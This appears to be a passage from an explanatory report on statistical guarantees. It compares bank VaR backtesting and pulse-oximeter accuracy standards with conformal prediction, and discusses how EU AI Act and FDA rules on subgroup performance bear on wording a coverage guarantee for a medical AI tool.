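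At a rate of 4%, a bank has about ten exceptions in 250 days, which is enough to put it in the red zone. The backtest could detect failures of this size, but only after the losses had occurred. Most of these banks calculated VaR from one to five years of past market movements, so the calm years before 2007 kept their VaR low well into the crisis.

It is harder to show that anyone misread the 99%. These studies record what the models did, not what traders or supervisors believed, and the Basel Committee openly described the limits of its test. It also discussed clusters of exceptions. If markets change abruptly, it wrote, the resulting exceptions "would all be occurring for the same reason", and a supervisor might respond more leniently than to ten separate failures. That leniency is fair for the first few days of a crisis, which a model may be unable to foresee, but much less fair if the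 limit is still too low months later, because by then the bank has the information it needs to raise it.

### The current backtest

The Basel Committee now lists its 1996 document as superseded. The current standard bases capital mainly on expected shortfall instead of VaR. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which addresses the size of extreme losses. It is calibrated to a period of market stress, which addresses the problem of estimating risk from calm years.

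The backtest has changed less. The framework published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, still bases the supervisor's response on the number of exceptions over 12 months, or 250 trading days. It adds a test of whether the risk model's daily profits and losses match those from the bank's own pricing systems. Under the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, an individual trading desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions to a 99% limit, or more than 30 to a 97.5% limit, in 12 months.

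Testing each desk separately can reveal failures masked by another desk's good results, much as group-conditional coverage does for groups of patients. But it can't show how exceptions are spread over time, because counts don't record their order.

Basel standards take effect only through national rules. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required banks to count their exceptions each quarter over the preceding 250 business days. The count determined the multiplier that banks had to apply to both ordinary VaR and a second VaR based on stressed markets.

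### The average error of a pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip and estimates the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Its reading is called SpO₂. The reference value, SaO₂, comes from a sample of arterial blood. To test a device, a laboratory lowers the oxygen supply of healthy volunteers in steps and compares the two values each time. The accuracy figure is the root mean square of the differences over all $N$ pairs:

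$$A_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\text{SpO}_{2,i} - \text{SaO}_{2,i}\big)^2}.$$

In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance recommending a limit of 3 percentage points for ordinary fingertip sensors, tested with at least 200 paired readings from ten or more volunteers. At least two of the volunteers, or 15% if that is more, should have dark skin.

A sample like this can easily hide a large error in a small group. Suppose that eight volunteers with light skin have an $A_{\text{rms}}$ of 2.0 points. For the two with dark skin, the device reads 3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, which makes their own $A_{\text{rms}}$ 3.9. The combined figure is

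$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 2.0^2 + 0.2 \times 3.9^2} \approx 2.5,$$

comfortably within the limit. The figure for the two could be as high as 5.4 before the device failed. Squaring also removes the direction of the error. A reading that is too low may lead to an unnecessary blood test, while one that is too high can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen, but $A_{\text{rms}}$ counts them equally.

### Low oxygen that the reading missed

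A doctor sees a single reading, such as 94%, not the average error. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues examined how often patients with a reassuring reading of 92–96% had an arterial saturation below 88%, using hospital records in which both measurements were taken within minutes of each other.

| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
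| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 pairs (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 pairs (3.6%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 pairs (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 pairs (6.2%) |

In both datasets, the oximeter missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. A modest bias is enough to cause this. Suppose the true values behind a reading of 94% are normally distributed around 94%, with 3.6% of them below 88%. If the device reads 2 points higher for one group, about 11.5% of the true values behind that reading are below 88% in that group.

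Later research has found a gap in the same direction but not of the same size. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19* (2022), found at least one such missed case in 28.5% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients. They also estimated that 1,903 patients' blood oxygen had fallen far enough to qualify for treatment before the oximeter showed it. For 451 of these patients, the oximeter never showed it. Among the others, it showed the drop a median of one hour later for Black patients than for White patients.

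The gap was smaller on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry*, also from 2022, Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues reported missed low oxygen in 19.6% of paired readings from Black patients and 15.6% of those from White patients.

Part of the difference may have causes other than skin colour. Hospital records give a patient's race but not their skin tone, and doctors take arterial blood mostly from patients they are worried about. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance from FDA, reports that the agency's expert panel attributed some of the gap to other factors, such as poor circulation. But the draft also cites laboratory studies suggesting that some devices are less accurate on dark skin, especially at low saturations. One of these studies dates from 2005, 15 years before Sjoding and colleagues measured the problem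 in hospitals.

The consequences may extend beyond emergency care. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), researchers at Mass General Brigham compared two ways of counting interrupted breathing during sleep. Scoring based on oxygen readings found about 20% fewer of the events visible in airflow in Black participants than in white ones. This is weaker evidence of a sensor error than the hospital studies because the reference is airflow, not arterial blood.

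### The FDA's draft guidance

In its draft, published on January 7, 2025, the FDA keeps the 3-point limit but asks for at least 150 volunteers and 3,000 pairs of measurements. Testers would sort volunteers into three groups by comparing their foreheads with a ten-step chart of skin tones, and each group would have to make up at least a quarter of the sample. They would also use an instrument to measure skin colour at the spot where the sensor touches the skin.

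The draft also limits how much the average error can differ between any two groups. The difference must be less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85% and less than 3.5 points between 70% and 85%. The manufacturer must show this with 95% confidence.

These criteria would expose a bias that the single figure can hide, but they don't directly limit the rate of missed cases. In the rough calculation above, a bias of 1.5 points instead of 2 would still raise that rate from 3.6% to about 9%. A device could also have the same average error in every group but a wider spread of errors in one. A limit on the rate of missed low oxygen in each group would be closer to what a doctor needs to know, although laboratory data from healthy volunteers may not predict that rate well for hospital patients.

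The draft's sample label says that a reading of 90% may correspond to an arterial saturation of 87–93%, but gives no probability for this range. If a device had an $A_{\text{rms}}$ of exactly 3 points and unbiased, normally distributed errors, about a third of readings would be off by more than 3 points. The share would be higher for a group whose readings were biased. The label also says that a trend can be more informative than a single reading. This is good advice for patients whose readings have a constant bias, because a device that always reads 2 points too high will still show a drop from 97% to 90%.

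The guidance is not yet final. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders* that commenters asked the agency in March 2025 to follow more closely an international standard then in development and to justify the larger sample. According to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page, the 2025 guidance will replace the 2013 one only once it is final. Taylor (2026) reported on October 2, 2026, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing the 2025 guidance was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not binding rules.

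The FDA expects that certain oximeters already on the market could meet the new criteria without significant changes, and it generally intends to review their updated labels within 30 days. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) describes a newly cleared sensor with an $A_{\text{rms}}$ of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". This is still one number for everybody, but a low overall value also limits how high the value for a large group can be. If people with dark skin provided a quarter of the test data, their $A_{\text{rms}}$ could be at most $1.6/\sqrt{0.25} = 3.2$ points, but the limit rises to 7.2 if they provided only 5%.

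### Comparison with conformal guarantees

The average hid differences between periods for the banks and between people for the oximeters, which affects who bears the failures. After a crisis, the same bank's limit may be too cautious for years. A patient whose skin causes a high reading will probably get another one next time, so repeating the measurement gives false reassurance.

The remedies also differ because skin tone is visible before a reading, whereas a crisis can't be identified in advance. An oximeter manufacturer can therefore name the groups beforehand and recruit enough people from each. A bank can only watch for signs such as rising volatility, and a limit that responds to them will still be late for a sudden shock. In O'Brien and Szerszen's data, a model that followed recent volatility had exceptions on 2.4–3.4% of crisis days. That was still too many, but Christoffersen's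 test detected clustering at only one of the five banks.

An average over days or readings gives little weight to rare conditions, just as marginal coverage gave little weight to the clinic's patients under 25. The table by Sjoding and colleagues corresponds directly to coverage given the set shown, because it counts errors only among patients whose reading looked safe.

But neither certificate rested on a distribution-free theorem. The 99% in VaR is a forecast from a bank's model, and nothing guarantees it even on average. $A_{\text{rms}}$ is a root-mean-square error, not a probability. Without an assumption about the shape of the errors, an $A_{\text{rms}}$ of 3 points implies only that at most 25% of readings are off by 6 points or more. If the errors were unbiased and normal, about 5% would be. A conformal range around each reading, calibrated on a hospital's own patients, would at least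 have guaranteed average coverage for patients like them.

Conformal prediction would not have protected the banks in the same way, because days before a crisis are not exchangeable with days during it. A threshold calibrated on calm years would have lost its guarantee when the crisis began.

The two cases also illustrate the impossibility theorem poorly, because it concerns queries that never recur. Oximeters are constantly used on patients from each of the three skin-tone groups, and a laboratory can test the device on each group. The 2013 oximeter guidance left large group errors undetected because it required as few as two volunteers with dark skin and assessed the device by one pooled figure, neither of which was mathematically necessary.

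## What regulators require and how a guarantee should be worded

The 2013 oximeter guidance allowed a single average error to represent everyone. The newer EU AI Act and FDA draft guidance on medical AI both call for performance figures for groups of people as well as an overall average. Neither requires a guarantee for each individual, but both contain phrases that a supplier or a hospital could read as requiring one.

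### Group figures in the EU AI Act

The Act's main technical rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment has moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is August 2, 2028.

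Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a supplier must provide instructions that include the accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may change it. "When appropriate", the supplier must also report performance for "specific persons or groups of persons". According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must also perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

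Neither article names a metric or a minimum level. A supplier might therefore declare "90% coverage" as its accuracy, although even random scores reach that figure if the sets are large enough. The declaration would be much more informative if it also gave the average set size.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the technical documentation that suppliers must prepare for the authorities. Suppliers must explain why their metrics are appropriate, how they labelled their data, and how accurate the system is overall and for specific persons or groups. This list omits the qualification "when appropriate", although all of it applies only "as applicable". Coverage for patients under 25 could therefore be in the supplier's file but not in the clinic's instructions. A supplier who knew this coverage was low would have trouble defending the omission, because Article 13 also requires the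 instructions to disclose known circumstances that may lead to health risks.

"Specific persons" more plausibly refers to kinds of people, although taken literally it could mean one named individual. A supplier can provide a coverage figure for one individual if the software monitors that patient daily, because coverage is then an average over the patient's own readings. For someone who sends in one photograph, the supplier has nothing to average, and the impossibility theorem rules out a useful guarantee without assumptions.

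Consistent performance over time also requires more than the original calibration. Suppose the blood-pressure clinic checks 78 new patients every quarter and raises an alarm at 13 misses, as in the earlier test for one group. Even if coverage stayed at exactly 90%, the clinic would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm over three years. To reduce that risk, it would need a higher cut-off, and therefore more labelled patients per quarter to detect a real drop as reliably.

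### The FDA's draft guidance on medical AI

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains draft recommendations for companies that want to sell medical devices with AI in the United States. The FDA marks the draft as non-binding and not yet for implementation. Taylor reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. The agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 (FDA, 2026).

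In the draft, the FDA warns that good results in some subgroups can mask poor results in others if a company evaluates only the whole population. It recommends breaking down performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment, with a confidence interval for every estimate. But only if a company makes a specific claim about a subgroup does it need enough patients for a statistically reliable result there, and "reasonable numbers" are enough for other subgroups.

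The draft's own example shows how little readers may learn from a reasonable number. An imaginary device screens 25,000 patients for "Disease X", which 20% of them have, and detects 84% of the cases. It detects 81.6% of the cases among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who are 1.3% of the sample. The FDA leaves placeholders for the subgroups' confidence intervals. If the disease is as common among American Indian and Alaska Native patients as in the whole sample, that group has about 65 cases and its 95% interval runs from roughly 70% to 90%, compared with 83% to 85% for the whole sample.

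The FDA also considers patients who never get a result. Some devices reject photographs that they classify as low quality, but these may actually be the difficult cases. The agency recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating performance as if the device had failed on all of them. If a skin classifier rejects 10% of photographs and its prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 90% of the rest, its worst-case coverage is 81%.

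The FDA's draft asks companies to include in their public summary a description of the "statistical confidence level of predictions", a phrase that invites the misreading more than any other in the draft. A company could write only "90%", and a doctor would naturally apply this to the prediction on the screen. The agency elsewhere suggests repeating measurements to find out how uncertain a device's outputs are, but this doesn't provide a probability of being right either, because a device that returns {eczema} every time for a patient with melanoma is perfectly repeatable.

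### What "calibrated" requires

According to Kladny and colleagues, the FUTURE-AI consensus guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare explicitly requires models to provide calibrated uncertainty outputs. In the usual sense, a model's probabilities are calibrated if the predictions it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than it seems. Suppose a tool prints "90%" next to every prediction set. The label is calibrated if 90% of all the sets contain the correct answer, because every case received the same figure. In the earlier example with 1,000 queries, the label would be calibrated even though sets with one answer were right only 84% of the time and larger sets 99%. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if she predicts a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days.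 A hospital that wants useful figures should also check whether they differ between easy and hard cases.

The table sets a 90% marginal guarantee against the main requirements.

| Requirement | What it concerns | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy (EU) | Average | Size of the sets, and coverage with the calibration set in use |
| Consistent performance (EU) | Average over time | Regular tests on new labelled cases |
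| Specific persons or groups (EU) | Subgroups | Coverage and number of cases for each named group |
| Information for interpreting outputs (EU) | The output shown | Coverage for single answers and for larger sets |
| Subgroup results (FDA) | Subgroups | Coverage for each group, with confidence intervals |
| Performance of doctor and device together (FDA) | Average over users and cases | A trial of doctors with and without the prediction sets |
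| Rejected cases (FDA) | Average over all cases | Share of cases rejected, and the worst-case figure |
| Calibrated uncertainty (FUTURE-AI) | Cases with the same stated figure | Figures that differ with difficulty, checked against outcomes |

None of these requirements needs per-query coverage, so a supplier can meet all of them despite the impossibility theorem. But a marginal guarantee alone doesn't fully satisfy any of them, except possibly the last.

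Kladny and colleagues list regulators among those who might misinterpret a valid guarantee, but give no example of a regulator doing so. The provisions quoted above don't mention conformal prediction. The risk that regulators will misread a guarantee is therefore only an inference from how the rules are worded, whereas published work in medicine and control engineering contains actual misreadings.

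### Correcting one sentence

Kladny and colleagues call for communication standards that make explicit what users can expect from a conformal method. Their own paper shows why. The introduction states that "for any new patient case", the set contains the true label with at least the chosen probability. Their formula a few pages later makes clear that they mean a random new patient, but a doctor could easily take the sentence as a promise about a particular patient.

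Suppose the skin clinic's tool displays a cruder version: "This answer is 90% certain to be in the set." The numbers are again invented. Each step below corrects one fault in this wording.

1. **The event.** Every answer on the screen is certainly in the set. The open question is whether the correct one is. *"The correct diagnosis is 90% certain to be in this set."*

2. **The average.** The 90% belongs to the method and not to this set. *"On average, the tool's sets contain the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of patients."*

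3. **The population and the period.** The theorem applies only to patients who are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. The clinic can't promise that about next year's patients, but it can report a test. *"Among 1,000 adults whom the clinic photographed from April to June 2026, the sets contained the correct diagnosis for 900."*

4. **The calibration size.** The clinic set its threshold with 500 photographs from January to March. If patients are independent draws from one population, the Beta distribution gives 95% confidence that coverage with this threshold is at least 87.7%. With 50 photographs, the same calculation would give only about 83%. *"The clinic calibrated the tool on 500 earlier photographs."*

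5. **The source of the labels.** Two dermatologists looked at each photograph, and the clinic counted a diagnosis as correct if they agreed on it. They disagreed about 50 further photographs, which the clinic left out of the 1,000. If the sets were wrong for all 50, coverage would be 900 of 1,050, or 86%. *"'Correct' means that two dermatologists agreed. The clinic left out 50 photographs on which they disagreed."*

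6. **The groups.** The clinic checked patients under 25 and found the correct diagnosis in the set for 30 of 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 59% to 87%, but it lies entirely below 90%. *"For patients under 25, the sets were right for 30 of 40. The clinic has not checked other groups."*

7. **The selection.** Doctors at this clinic act on single diagnoses and refer the other patients to a specialist. *"When the tool showed only one diagnosis, it was right for 504 of 600 patients."*

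With the steps combined, the statement reads:

> The clinic set this tool to list the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average, using 500 photographs from January to March 2026. Among 1,000 other adults photographed from April to June, the tool listed it for 900. "Correct" means that two dermatologists agreed. The clinic left out 50 photographs on which they disagreed. When the tool listed only one diagnosis, it was right for 504 of 600 patients. For patients under 25, the list included the correct diagnosis for 30 of 40. The clinic has not checked other groups. None of these figures is the probability that the list includes the correct diagnosis for an individual patient.

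The counts show how much evidence is behind each figure. Without them, "75% for patients under 25" would look as solid as "90% overall", although it rests on 40 people instead of 1,000. The FDA also uses counts in its example. Of 1,000 patients, the device correctly identifies 168 of the 200 who have Disease X and wrongly flags 136 of the 800 who don't.

The statement also separates the target from the test result. The 90% in the first sentence comes from a theorem and depends on its assumptions. The 900 of 1,000 is a count of past results, so it stays true even if the patients change in July. But after a change of camera or a model update, it would be a poor guide to later patients, and the clinic would have to repeat the test.

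### Two examples of existing documentation

MAPIE is an open-source Python library for conformal prediction. Its *Conditional Conformal Prediction* page explains that some methods adapt the interval to each query but that the guarantees "are still marginal". It advises users to test coverage on separate data and suggests calibrating separately for each predicted class. For the skin tool, calibrating by class would give a guarantee for patients whose most probable diagnosis, according to the model, is eczema. Such a guarantee is closer to what a doctor sees on the screen than an average over all patients.

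The page is less careful in two places. It promises guarantees for "all subgroups of interest", but the method covers only the groups that the user has specified. The formula for per-query coverage also lacks a term. It requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every measurable } f,$$

and with $f = 1$, this would mean that the sets never contain the correct answer. The correct condition, as Gibbs and colleagues state it, subtracts $1-\alpha$ from the indicator. The formula later on the page that gives the actual guarantee includes this term, so the slip probably won't affect anybody's results. But a user who wants to check what the library promises would be confused.

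The second example is a research paper, *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026), which presents a faster way to run the original form of conformal prediction, which doesn't split the data. It states the guarantee for the "target data distribution" and warns that a user who asks for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% with a small calibration set. Over 50 random calibration sets for each of 11 image collections, ordinary split conformal prediction had average coverage of 90.7%, but 23% of the runs fell below 89.5%. A clinic could use the same format to tell doctors about the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

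The abstract could still mislead readers, because it describes the method as "retaining the formal guarantee". In the limitations section, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu explain that the guarantee doesn't hold when they combine the method with their fast training procedure, which relies on an approximation. They recommend this combination and use it in their main results. They found negligible differences from exact calculations, so the practical effect is probably small. But a supplier who copied the abstract into a product's instructions would be claiming a formal guarantee that the product doesn't have. A guarantee statement should therefore also make clear whether the theorem behind it covers the version in use.

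### Will anybody read the longer statement?

The corrected statement is about ten times as long as the faulty one, and a busy doctor may skip it. But short statements can be misunderstood too. The statements about confidence intervals that most psychologists got wrong were each one sentence long.

In its draft, the FDA reports research in which people found a model card, a standard summary of an AI model, easier to digest if they could expand its sections one by one. It also reports that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding, and that appropriate information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. It names no studies in these passages. Trust and willingness to use a device are also the wrong outcomes for this purpose, because a good statement about the skin tool should make doctors trust single diagnoses less than they would if they saw only "90%". The agency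 also warns that additional information can sometimes detract from understanding.

This evidence favours a short first line with the details one click away. The first line should give the figure for the decision the doctor is about to make. When the tool shows one diagnosis, the line could read: "Single diagnoses from this tool were right for 84 of 100 patients. Its results are less reliable under age 25." This is twice as long as the faulty sentence but still only 20 words. The overall 90%, the calibration size and the source of the labels can go in the expandable part, where a hospital's purchasing department or a regulator will look for them.

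A clinic or supplier can test whether the new wording works. The FDA recommends checking that users can find, understand and apply important information, in some cases by recording how they interpret a device's output and what they do next. A supplier could show half of a group of doctors the faulty sentence and the other half the new one, then ask how likely it is that a single diagnosis for a 22-year-old is correct. A good answer would be "probably below 84%, but nobody has measured it". If 30% of doctors gave such an answer with the faulty sentence and 60% with the new one, about 42 doctors per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

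Better wording doesn't make the tool safer for patients under 25. The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant risk in a subpopulation may not be enough to control that risk. If the sets miss the correct diagnosis for a quarter of these patients, the clinic should calibrate separately for them or stop using the tool for that age group.
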